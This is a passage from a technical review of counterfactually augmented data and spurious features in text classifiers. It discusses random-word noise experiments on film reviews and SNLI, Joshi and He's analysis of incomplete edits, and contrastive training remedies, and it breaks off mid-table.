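The effect of penalties is also hard to separate from the effects of other settings. Puli and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group of the CelebA photographs varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Larger values gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what the ridge calculation predicts for moderate penalties. But Puli and colleagues changed both settings together, and they attribute the improvement to unstable training that keeps margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations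 and Compressibility* (2025) supports a separate role for the learning rate. In its experiments on coloured digits, large updates repeatedly undid a network's growing use of colour.

The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on a spurious feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common algorithms, SGD and Adam, on artificial data with a complex causal feature and a simple spurious one. The network trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while the one trained with Adam learned more of the causal feature and did better on the test set. The inputs were equally clean for both, so noise doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who attributes a network's reliance on a spurious feature to noise should therefore check that the reliance persists under a different algorithm.

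Feature quality offers a more direct test. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. This fits the noise account if "hard to extract" means "noisy", but it also fits the idea that networks learn easy features first.

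The two ideas differ on when added counterexamples should help most. In the worked example, for a domain where genre is uninformative, removing the weight on genre lowers the error by 0.09 when the noise variance is 1 and by 0.24 when it is 3. So the noise account predicts a larger benefit when the model extracts the causal feature less accurately. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found the opposite in artificial learning problems, where counterexamples helped less when the better feature was harder to extract. When counterexamples made up about 1 per cent of the data or less, models tended to switch to another weak feature. The counterexamples were not edited pairs, and the problems were much simpler than film reviews, but the result favours explanations based on how networks learn rather than on fixed noise in the features.

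## Testing the explanation by replacing words with random ones

It is hard to confirm from outside that a network measures causal features with error, so Kaushik and colleagues added noise themselves. If noise in the causal features makes a classifier rely more on genre words, adding more of it should increase that reliance, and adding noise to the genre words should reduce it.

### The procedure

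1. Mark the rationales. In the 1,707 film reviews, these are the words that an editor changed to reverse the verdict.
2. In each training review, replace a share of the rationales with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The share goes from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. In a separate series, do the same to the non-rationales.
3. Train a classifier on the altered reviews with their labels unchanged.
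4. Test it on unaltered text: original film reviews, revised film reviews, Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.
5. Repeat five times and average the results.

Adding noise to the rationales might turn "a tedious horror film with awful acting" into "a lantern horror film with Tuesday acting". Adding noise to the other words would keep "tedious" and "awful" and replace the rest with random words. The training data comes only from original reviews. The revised copies are used to identify the rationales and as one of the test sets.

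Kaushik and colleagues predict that noise on the rationales should make the model rely on spurious features and so lower accuracy, especially out of domain. They also predict that noise on the other words should lower accuracy in domain but lead to comparatively better accuracy out of domain. Out-of-domain accuracy can fall and still fit this second prediction if in-domain accuracy falls more.

In the abstract of the published version, Kaushik and colleagues also suggest a "speculative" use of the procedure, which is to check whether an automatic method has found the causal words in a text. But the same results can't support both uses, because we can test the explanation only if we assume that the editors marked the causal words, and we can test the marking only if we assume the explanation.

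### What the worked example predicts

The two-feature model gives more detailed predictions. The next table reports new calculations of how often the sign of the prediction is right. They use the worked example with a reading error of variance 1 on the praise, and further noise is added only in training. In the new domain, genre and praise are unrelated.

| Noise added in training | Original reviews | New domain | Revised reviews |
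|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| Variance 2 on praise | 72.7 | 67.3 | 60.8 |
| Unlimited on praise | 63.4 | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| Variance 2 on genre | 73.7 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Unlimited on genre | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Replacing words of praise with random ones should reduce accuracy least on original reviews, more on reviews from a new domain, and most on revised reviews, where accuracy can fall below 50 per cent. Replacing words about genre should have small effects in the opposite order.

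Replacing words differs slightly from adding a reading error. When half the praise is missing from the training reviews, the classifier gives each remaining word of praise a larger weight, while the test reviews still contain all their praise. Partial replacement should therefore still do harm, but less than the formula suggests.

### Results on film reviews

The table gives accuracy in per cent before any replacement and after complete replacement. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the balanced Amazon, Twitter and Yelp sets.

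| Model | Words replaced | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM | All rationales | 76.7 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | All others | 78.0 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BiLSTM | None | 81.5 | 49.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 | 71.2 |
| BiLSTM | All rationales | 63.8 | 29.7 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
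| BiLSTM | All others | 71.7 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | All rationales | 69.0 | 31.8 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | All others | 71.3 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

The SVM's results match the predictions in every column. With the rationales replaced by random words, it still classifies film reviews fairly well but is close to guessing on all three other kinds of text. With the non-rationales replaced instead, its accuracy falls by about ten points on film reviews and rises on everything else. Its accuracy on Yelp is higher when only half of the non-rationales are replaced, at 84.1 per cent, than when all of them are.

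Partial noise on the rationales is a better comparison for the worked example, because complete noise leaves the model nothing else to learn from. With half the rationales replaced, the SVM's losses follow the predicted order, with 3.3 points lost on original reviews, between 4.2 and 9.5 on the three outside sources, and 18.3 on revised reviews.

The scores on revised reviews also show which words the classifier relies on. A classifier that ignored the edited words would give a review and its revised copy the same answer. One answer would be wrong, so its accuracies on the two sets would add up to 100. With complete noise on the rationales, they add up to 93.8 for the SVM and 100.8 for BERT, compared with 139.6 and 169.6 without noise. Both models therefore depend almost entirely on words that the editors left alone.

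The SVM's total is below 100, so the edited words mislead it in some reviews. This may be because editors leave concessions in place. A negative review may praise the music, for example, and once the complaints are gone, the classifier learns to associate praise with negative reviews. This could also explain why the SVM does slightly worse than guessing on Amazon reviews, and the BiLSTM on both Amazon and Yelp.

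### Why BERT fits less well

BERT's results match the first prediction but not the second. Replacing all the non-rationales lowers its score by 16.1 points on film reviews and by 14.4, 17.7 and 13.6 points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. The losses are about the same in and out of domain, so there is little or no relative improvement.

The results in the middle of the range are worse for the explanation. With half the non-rationales replaced, BERT loses only 1.6 points on film reviews but 4.5 on Amazon, 5.4 on Yelp and 14.3 on tweets. The results with less noise look better for it. With 30 per cent replaced, BERT gains 3.0 points on Amazon and 1.4 on Yelp, although it loses 0.6 on tweets.

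The noise account can explain why BERT gains little, because if BERT already recognizes praise well, noise on genre has almost nothing to correct. But it doesn't explain a large loss. The loss is more likely to come from BERT's use of the surrounding words to interpret each word. When most of a review is random, "hardly worth the praise" may lose the words that show it is a complaint. This affects an SVM over single words less, since it never used word order.

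A typical film review also has more non-rationales than rationales, so replacing all the words of one type scrambles more text in the second series. Kaushik and colleagues mark on their graphs the point where the number of non-rationales replaced equals the total number of rationales. The imbalance makes the SVM's gains more impressive and BERT's losses less damaging to the explanation.

### Irregularities in the published figures

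BERT's accuracy on revised reviews jumps from 82.2 to 92.8 per cent when random words replace only 10 per cent of the non-rationales. This is limited support for the explanation, because the same level of noise also raises accuracy when automatic methods pick the words. In those four series, accuracy rises to between 91.2 and 93.4 per cent, whether the noise replaces the picked words or the rest. Only noise in the human rationales lowers it, to 78.1 per cent.

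The jump probably comes from the noise-free starting point. BERT's scores without noise, 87.4 per cent on originals and 82.2 on revisions, are identical to those Kaushik and colleagues published in 2019. If they reused those numbers, the jump compares two separate training runs. Alternatively, a few random words may reduce overfitting. In either case, the jump is weak evidence about causal features, and the slope between 10 and 100 per cent noise is more reliable.

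The SVM's starting accuracy on original reviews is also odd, at 87.8 per cent here but 80.0 per cent elsewhere in the same paper for an SVM trained on the same 1,707 reviews. All 42 of the SVM's film-review scores in the experiment with human rationales, before and after adding noise, correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 245, which is the size of the validation set. The test set has 488 reviews. Averages over five runs would rarely all correspond to whole numbers, so these scores probably come from single runs on the validation set, which Kaushik and colleagues also used to choose the SVM's settings.

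With 245 reviews, the standard error of each score is between two and three points. On original reviews, the SVM lost 11.1 points with noise on the rationales and 9.8 with noise on the other words, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling error. The changes on revised reviews and on Amazon and Yelp reviews with noise on the rationales are much too large to come from sampling error, but the 1.5-point gain on Yelp with noise on the other words could.

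An earlier experiment gives another reason for caution about the in-domain figures. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the training reviews instead of replacing them. The SVM got 57.8 per cent of original reviews right and BERT 49.2 per cent, against 76.7 and 69.0 with random replacements. Both procedures remove the same information. Different starting scores could explain some of the SVM's 19-point gap, but not BERT's 20-point gap. The noise account can explain the high in-domain accuracy only if the unedited words reveal enough about the verdict, and these results leave it uncertain how much they reveal.

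### Pairs of sentences and the number of words

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with BERT on natural language inference, using pairs from the SNLI dataset in which people had highlighted the relevant words. Many pairs have only one or two highlighted words, too few for gradual replacement, so they kept pairs with at least ten. No neutral pair had that many, so the task was to tell entailment from contradiction. Each class made up half the training pairs.

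The tests used SNLI, pairs with a revised first or second sentence, and two test sets from MultiNLI. Replacing all the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 19.7 points in domain and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on the other sets. Replacing all the other words lowered it by 6.2 points in domain and 2.3 to 5.5 elsewhere.

This comparison supports the explanation only if both series replace a similar amount of text. A pair of short sentences with ten or more highlighted words may have few other words, and replacing them would do little harm whatever their role. As a control, Kaushik and colleagues reran the experiment on pairs in which the numbers of highlighted and remaining words were within 30 per cent of each other.

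| Test data | Highlighted words, all pairs | Other words, all pairs | Highlighted words, balanced pairs | Other words, balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −19.7 | −6.2 | −20.3 | −15.1 |
| Revised first sentence | −21.3 | −2.3 | −15.4 | −4.4 |
| Revised second sentence | −31.5 | −5.5 | −17.4 | −8.4 |
| MultiNLI, matched | −22.3 | −4.8 | −19.5 | −12.2 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | −25.4 | −5.1 | −21.7 | −15.0 |

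Highlighted words still matter more on every test set, but the difference is much smaller. Averaged over the four sets outside SNLI, it drops from about 21 points to about 8.5. Much of the original contrast may have come from the number of words, though the balanced pairs are a different selection and may also differ in other ways.

Whether the second prediction holds also depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. A model that starts closer to 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing, has less to lose, so another measure is the share of its accuracy above 50 per cent that remains after noise. In the main experiment, BERT keeps 85 per cent of this margin on SNLI after noise on the other words, and between 81 and 90 per cent on the remaining sets, so this measure shows no clear relative improvement out of domain. With balanced pairs, it keeps 62 per cent on SNLI, more than 70 per cent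 on the revised pairs and less than 50 per cent on both MultiNLI sets.

The revised pairs are a less demanding test than MultiNLI, because they are edited SNLI pairs and MultiNLI comes from different kinds of text. On MultiNLI, the balanced control goes against the prediction. More than half of the loss on MultiNLI appears when the first 10 per cent of words are replaced with random ones, which suggests general sensitivity to strange text more than a gradual shift of weight between features.

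### Reviews that people had highlighted

The edited words are one way to find rationales. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used another in 2007, when they asked people to highlight the phrases in film reviews that supported the label. Some of these reviews are over 2,600 tokens long, too long for BERT, so Kaushik and colleagues used Longformer, a pretrained network built for long texts. The table gives accuracy on film reviews of the same kind and on Yelp reviews.

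| Model | Test data | No words replaced | All highlighted words | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Film reviews | 87.5 | 76.5 | 50.0 |
| SVM | Yelp | 76.2 | 59.3 | 61.6 |
| BiLSTM | Film reviews | 80.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| BiLSTM | Yelp | 50.5 | 50.1 | 70.0 |
| Longformer | Film reviews | 97.5 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Longformer | Yelp | 88.6 | 62.2 | 84.7 |

Longformer gives the clearest support among the pretrained networks. Noise on the highlighted words costs it far more on Yelp than on film reviews, and noise on the other words does the opposite. With 60 per cent of the other words replaced, it has lost 11.1 points on film reviews but is slightly better than before on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. BERT's behaviour on the shorter reviews is therefore not common to all pretrained networks. (The text of the paper gives Longformer a gain of 3.9 points on Yelp after complete replacement, but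 the tables show a loss of that size.)

The BiLSTM produced the most surprising result. When trained on clean reviews, it did no better than guessing on Yelp. After random words replaced everything except the highlighted phrases in the training reviews, its accuracy on Yelp rose to 70 per cent, while its accuracy on film reviews dropped by more than 22 points. A small network may have trouble finding the few phrases that matter in reviews this long, and the noise may keep it from relying on other words.

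The SVM's results are less clear. As noise on the unhighlighted words rises to 80 per cent, its accuracy falls by 12 points on film reviews and 2.9 on Yelp. With more noise, accuracy on film reviews falls to chance. This may be because the highlighted phrases are a small part of a long review, so the random words eventually swamp them. For Yelp, comparing accuracy only at the lowest and highest noise levels would suggest that highlighted and unhighlighted words matter about equally (losses of 16.9 and 14.6 points).

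### Words chosen by attention or saliency

The human marks would add nothing if any set of informative words gave the same pattern, so Kaushik and colleagues let two automatic methods choose the words. One uses attention, the weights a BiLSTM uses to combine the words of a review. The other uses saliency, a score for how strongly a model's output responds to each word. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after complete replacement in the 1,707 reviews.

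| Model | How words were chosen | Chosen words: film reviews | Chosen words: Yelp | Other words: film reviews | Other words: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Human edits | −11.1 | −28.4 | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| SVM | Attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| SVM | Saliency | −10.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −1.3 |
| BERT | Human edits | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| BERT | Attention | +2.9 | −14.8 | −20.2 | −26.2 |
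| BERT | Saliency | −5.8 | −1.0 | −34.3 | −30.6 |

Replacing either the words that humans edited or the words chosen by saliency leaves the SVM with about 77 per cent accuracy on film reviews, so the two sets are about equally important in domain. But its accuracy on Yelp is 51.5 per cent with the edited words replaced and 72.2 per cent with the salient words replaced. The editors picked out words that help on other kinds of text, which their importance in film reviews alone doesn't explain.

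BERT loses little accuracy when the automatically chosen words are replaced, but a great deal when the other words are. These methods may pick too few words for BERT to learn from, or the wrong ones. BERT's 14.8-point loss on Yelp after noise was added to the attended words is probably a failed run or a misprint, since accuracy was 85.4 per cent with 90 per cent of those words replaced and there was no such drop on Amazon reviews.

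The results for automatic methods on the highlighted reviews need more caution. For the SVM, the published figures for noise on the chosen words are the same for attention and saliency at every noise level and on every test set. Two different selections of words would not produce identical figures throughout, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### What the design can separate

The fact that replacing the rationales with random words lowers accuracy is weak evidence for the explanation. People chose those words because they bear on the label, so scrambling them would harm any classifier that learns from text, even one that never uses a spurious feature. The difference between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is more informative. Scrambling the rationales lowers the SVM's accuracy by 11 points on film reviews and 28 on Yelp, while scrambling other words raises accuracy on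 Yelp. The importance of the rationales alone gives no particular reason to expect the larger drop on Yelp or the gain there.

The experiment supports the idea that spurious words can take the place of causal ones, but even this contrast does not show that noise is why models use spurious features in the first place. Explanations based on large margins, or on networks learning easy features first, also predict that a model will turn to genre when praise becomes harder to use and return to praise when genre becomes useless.

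Researchers have met similar problems when testing methods that rank a network's inputs by importance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, which removes the supposedly important parts of every image, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy drops. It alters both the training and the test images. Otherwise, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains, the drop may come from the altered images looking unfamiliar rather than from the missing information. Kaushik and colleagues alter only the training text, so their classifiers learn from partly random reviews but are tested on fluent ones. This mismatch probably contributes to BERT's losses.

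A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how large that contribution is. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts remove-and-retrain to text and, at each step, compares removing the top-ranked words with removing the same share of words at random. In the film review experiments, adding noise to the non-rationales is only a partial substitute for this baseline, because it affects a different number of words and leaves all the rationales intact.

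The positions of the random words can also reveal the label. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem for images, where a retrained network can learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose editors change more words in negative film reviews than in positive ones. Adding noise to the rationales would then put more random words in negative reviews, and BERT could learn to use them to predict a negative label. Clean test reviews lack this cue, so accuracy would drop for a reason unrelated to genre.

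Redundancy, by contrast, hides the importance of words. A review usually expresses its verdict several times, so a classifier can still learn from the remaining mentions when some are replaced. Accordingly, half of the full noise on the rationales causes less than a third of the SVM's total loss on film reviews. If low noise levels do no harm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the affected words are unimportant.

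Out-of-domain accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on spurious features, and an experiment with photographs shows how it may not reflect that reliance. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, shuffled the background pixels in photographs of nine classes of object and added these copies to the originals. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 53.3 per cent on images whose background came from another class, and from 82.0 to 83.5 per cent on ordinary images, where they had expected a small loss.

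Chang and colleagues then measured reliance on the background more directly. They replaced the background with one from a particular wrong class and recorded how much the network's probability for that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training and 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds. The rise was only 7.4 points when they instead painted over the object with a generative model and trained the network not to predict the object's class. Yet this method gave lower accuracy on misleading backgrounds than shuffling did (50.0 against 53.3 per cent). Chang and colleagues think shuffling helped partly by giving the network more training images of each object.

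Their method keeps the original images and adds altered copies, so its results do not directly check the text experiments, which replace the originals. Similar methods exist for text. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) augments data by replacing suspected shortcuts with random words, and *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (2022) builds extra training examples around human rationales.

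### Varying the noise while the edits are present

These experiments test whether noise moves weight to the spurious feature. Kaushik and colleagues never add noise to a training set that contains revised reviews, so the results don't show whether counterfactual edits then remove that weight, or whether the gain from CAD depends on how noisy the causal features are.

The existing dataset would allow a direct test without any new editing. One training set would contain all 1,707 originals, and the other would contain 853 originals and their revised copies, for a total of 1,706 texts. The rationales are known in both sets, since in a revised review they are the words the editor put in. One would then apply the same noise to both sets and measure how much better a model trained on the second does out of domain.

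The worked example again assumes an existing reading error of variance 1, noise added only in training, and balanced edits. In a new domain where genre and praise are unrelated, it gives the following accuracies.

| Noise added to both training sets | Originals | Originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Variance 2 on praise | 67.3 | 73.2 |
| Variance 2 on genre | 73.0 | 73.2 |
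| Unlimited on genre | 73.2 | 73.2 |

The gain from the revisions rises from about 1 point to about 6 when praise becomes noisier, and disappears when genre becomes useless. Accuracy with the revisions stays at 73.2 per cent because a model that uses only praise predicts the same signs whatever positive weight it gives praise. Real classifiers would lose some accuracy even with the revisions, because they would have fewer intact words to learn from. At very high noise levels they would learn little from either training set, so noise levels from 0 to about 50 per cent are the most useful.

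If CAD helps mainly by adding new wording, its gain should persist when the non-rationales are random, because the editors' new words would remain. If the gain stayed the same or shrank as the rationales became noisier, that would count against the noise account. A growing gain would support the noise account, but it would also fit the idea that networks learn easy features first, since random replacement makes praise harder to learn. Testing both a linear model and a network would help distinguish these explanations.

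When noise is added to the non-rationales, a review and its revised copy should get the same random words in the same places, so that the pair still shares its unedited text. A third series should replace the same number of words as the other two, chosen without regard to the marks, to measure the effect of strange text alone. It would also help to test on reviews with the same noise as the training set, so that the training and test data match.

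When a program generates the revised copies, noise could either turn the wrong words into nonsense or flip a spurious feature along with the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* argues that the nonsense does less harm.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) studies accidental errors, but the distinction also applies to deliberate random replacement. Random replacement produces nonsense and never a flipped genre, so it should weaken the revised copies without making them misleading.

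Finally, the test sets need to be large. With 488 reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 80 per cent is about 1.8 points, which is more than the 1-point gain that the worked example predicts without added noise. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp sets are therefore better suited than the revised reviews. For the SVM, one can also check whether the weights on words such as "horror" and "romantic" move as predicted at each noise level, even where the change in accuracy is too small to detect.

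## Checking whether the edits cover all the causal features

In the calculations so far, each review had one causal feature, the praise, and every edit changed it. Real text usually has several causal features, and an editor who must make minimal changes will leave some of them unchanged. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He show how a model trained on these edits can learn to ignore the causal features that editors didn't change.

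Their example comes from natural language inference. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, that the two children are eating something, follows from the first. An editor can make the second contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, number words occur equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns that numbers don't matter.

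### A model with several causal features

The model is anticausal, like Kaushik and colleagues' second model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, all features vary independently, the causal features x_r around yμ_r and the spurious features x_s around yμ_s. μ_r and μ_s contain one number for each feature, which sets how strongly that feature follows the label. As in Kaushik and colleagues' anticausal model, the spurious features get some weight even without measurement noise.

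An edit adds a vector z to the features and flips the label. A complete edit adds −2yμ_r to the causal features and nothing to the spurious ones. It moves the causal features from around yμ_r to around −yμ_r, where the new label would have put them. The spurious features now have the same values with both labels, so their covariance with the label is zero in the pooled data. With equal numbers of originals and revisions, the weights are

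w = [Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0]

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the causal features. Joshi and He call this the invariant model, because it ignores everything whose relation to the label could change.

Editors change some causal features, x_r1, and leave the others, x_r2, unchanged. Each value of x_r2 therefore occurs once with each label, just as each value of x_s does. Nothing in the pooled data distinguishes x_r2 from x_s, so both get zero weight.

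### How much the edits have to cover

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares incomplete edits with no edits. It assumes that every feature has a variance of 1 given the label and that the squares of the entries in μ_r add up to 1, as do those in μ_s. In the new domain, the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The error is the average squared difference from the invariant model's predictions. Let m be the sum of the squares in μ_r for the edited features alone, which is the share of the causal signal that the edits cover. Under these assumptions, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits when m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

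Under these assumptions the threshold should be 0.5. The error without edits is 1/6, as their Appendix A says. For incomplete edits, the appendix gives

1/2 + m/(1 + m) − m

The last term comes from the covariance between the two models' predictions. To calculate it, Joshi and He leave out the covariance between x_r1 and x_r2, which exists because both follow the label. Elsewhere in the proof they include it. Restoring it changes the last term to 2m/(1 + m), and the error becomes

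(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

This equals 1/6 when m is 0.5. The 0.767 figure therefore depends on omitting the covariance from only one term. If the edited and unedited causal features were unrelated in the new domain, the threshold would be about 0.60.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse the same problem with a different linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant. They measure the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. With Joshi and He's values, their formula gives a cosine of √0.5 without edits and √m with incomplete edits, so the break-even point is again m = 0.5.

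The threshold depends on how strong the spurious features are. If the squared entries of μ_s add up to S instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + S). With S = 0.25, the edits would have to cover 80 per cent of the causal signal to be worthwhile. So incomplete edits are most likely to do harm when there is little spurious signal to remove.

The next table gives new calculations from the same model, again for a domain where the spurious features are uninformative. In that domain, a model trained only on the original examples is right 76.0 per cent of the time.

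| Causal signal covered by the edits | Accuracy with equal numbers of originals and revisions | Best share of revisions | Accuracy at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69.1 | 12% | 77.5 |
| 50% | 76.0 | 18% | 79.3 |
| 75% | 80.7 | 30% | 81.4 |
| 100% | 84.1 | 50% | 84.1 |

An equal mixture of original and edited examples is best only if the edits change every causal feature. Otherwise, adding more originals helps because the model keeps some weight on the causal features that weren't edited, though it also keeps some on the spurious ones.

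Varying the edits helps more. When there are many small causal features and every edit changes the same half of them, accuracy is 76.0 per cent. If each edit changes a different random half, accuracy rises to 83.4 per cent, nearly as high as with complete edits. Each edit can therefore miss some causal features, as long as the edits together cover all of them.

One weakness of the model is that an edit covering less than half of the causal signal leaves a text whose causal features still favour the old label on average, whereas real editors have to make the new label correct. To include this requirement in the causal setting, let the verdict be p + q plus label noise, where p is praise for the acting and q is praise for the script, independent and each with a variance of 1. An editor who changes only p has to outweigh q as well, so p becomes −p − 2q. If both features are measured perfectly,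 each still gets its true weight of 1. If each is measured with an error of variance 1, the weights change from (0.50, 0.50) on originals to (0.57, 0.29) on an equal mixture of originals and edits. In this setting, incomplete edits are harmful only because the causal features are noisy.

### Training on one kind of edit at a time

Joshi and He tested the prediction on the SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had revised. They used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six types: changing a negation, changing a quantity, swapping words for others of the same part of speech (lexical edits), inserting words, deleting words, and replacing whole phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

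| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on other insertions by 4.4 points but reduced it by 7.3 points on lexical edits and 14.3 on negation. Phrase edits transferred better, probably because the category is broad enough to include changes like those in the other types.

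The negation test has only 80 examples, so each score has a standard error of about five points. The unedited baseline also varies with the choice of examples. In an appendix, Joshi and He average it over five random subsets of SNLI. Compared with that average, training on insertions still scores 4.0 points lower on lexical edits and 9.0 lower on negation, but training on lexical edits scores higher on all six tests. The evidence of harm is therefore fairly good for insertions and weak for lexical edits.

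A similar pattern appeared in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The training data had 9,427 examples, of which 683 were revisions of one type. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6 to 72.9 per cent but lowered it on lexical edits from 65.8 to 63.2. Lexical edits, however, raised accuracy on all five types tested. One type of edit can be enough if it happens to involve many causal features.

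To test whether variety helps, Joshi and He added one type of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 SNLI examples in total. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of edit types increased. Since the amount of data didn't change, variety is the most likely reason.

In sentiment analysis, Fan and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on CAD tended to fail on sentences with complicated structure. For example, one reviewer calls a film predictable but says it has style and some depth. The model trained on originals rated this positive with a probability of 0.99, while the one trained on CAD leaned slightly towards negative. Fan and colleagues suggest that minimal edits change words much more often than sentence structure, so the model learns to neglect structure. They picked these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

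### What noise can explain about data size and pretraining

On MNLI, CAD beat the same amount of unedited SNLI data when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, but unedited data did better when there were more. On BoolQ, CAD did about as well as unedited data at around 1,000 examples, and adding more CAD made the results worse. CAD also helped less with a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2 per cent on MNLI with CAD and 59.7 without it, whereas RoBERTa scored 70.0 with CAD and 73.8 without it.

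If the noise comes from imperfect learning, the noise account can explain why the benefit shrinks, because more data and better pretraining leave less spurious weight for the edits to remove. Tests by Ravuru and Srivastava on models trained on MNLI fit this idea. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten suspect patterns, while RoBERTa relied on only six and did not rely on the contradiction patterns that BERT used.

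But a shrinking benefit should only approach zero, and RoBERTa's became a loss. In Kaushik and colleagues' causal model, when the causal feature is measured perfectly, training gives the same weights with and without edits. Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy if the feature still correlates with the label in the new domain. That may account for part of RoBERTa's loss, since Gururangan and colleagues found similar shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI. It can't fully explain the results on single types of edit, because those test sets contain each original and its revision, so the words they share occur with both labels and don't help a model that relies on them. A model that had only stopped relying on such spurious words should do better on these tests, but the one trained on insertions did worse on four of the six. To explain that, the noise account has to assume incomplete edits or something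 like them.

The size of the loss on MNLI is also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 70.4 per cent on one half of the MNLI test data, whether it was trained with CAD or with the same amount of ordinary data. On the other half, it scored 0.5 points lower with CAD. Fan and colleagues report that CAD generally did better than an equal amount of original data, except with a small BiLSTM on natural language inference. These results are stronger evidence that CAD gives RoBERTa little reliable benefit on inference than that it makes RoBERTa several points worse.

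### Correlations that the editors introduce

Editors can also create or strengthen spurious correlations. For example, an edit that adds praise may also make a review longer. In SNLI, negation words were already correlated with contradiction. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that the correlation between negation and contradiction was even stronger in the CAD set.

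They measured the effect with a stress test that appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which adds a negation without changing the answer. RoBERTa got 49.6 per cent right after training on CAD and 57.5 per cent after training on the same amount of unedited data. On real MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, it got 55.7 and 63.3 per cent respectively. Qiu and colleagues also found a drop on their negation test, from 52.5 to 45.8 per cent for RoBERTa and from 41.0 to 35.4 per cent for BERT.

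CAD also strengthened the link between entailment and high word overlap between sentences. Joshi and He tested the effect of this on HANS, which contains sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings. Models got fewer than 10 per cent of the non-entailments right whether or not they were trained on CAD, so the test was too hard to show whether the edits had made them rely more on word overlap.

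Negation is both a causal feature and the source of a shortcut. It reverses the meaning of many sentences, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will also do well on pairs where an editor added "not" to create a contradiction. Some of the unedited baseline's lead on negation edits may come from this shortcut. In the stress test, training on CAD strengthens the shortcut when the edits include many negations. Adding more negation edits would therefore help only if their labels varied. For example, an editor could add "not" to both sentences and keep the entailment.

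### Changing the training method

Some remedies keep the edits as they are and try to stop the model from ignoring the rest of the text. PairCFR, from Qiu and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss to the usual training loss. The contrastive loss pulls together the network's representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. Each original shares a training batch with its revision, which differs only in the edited words, and with unrelated examples of the opposite label, which differ in many other ways. Pushing the original's representation away from those of the unrelated examples encourages the network to represent more than the edited words.

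The next table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy on five out-of-domain tests for inference and four for sentiment. The contrastive method without CAD created extra examples by translating text into another language and back. All methods used the same amount of training data.

| Training method | Inference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 64.7 | 87.1 |
| Ordinary data, contrastive loss | 65.9 | 89.3 |
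| CAD | 63.8 | 87.7 |
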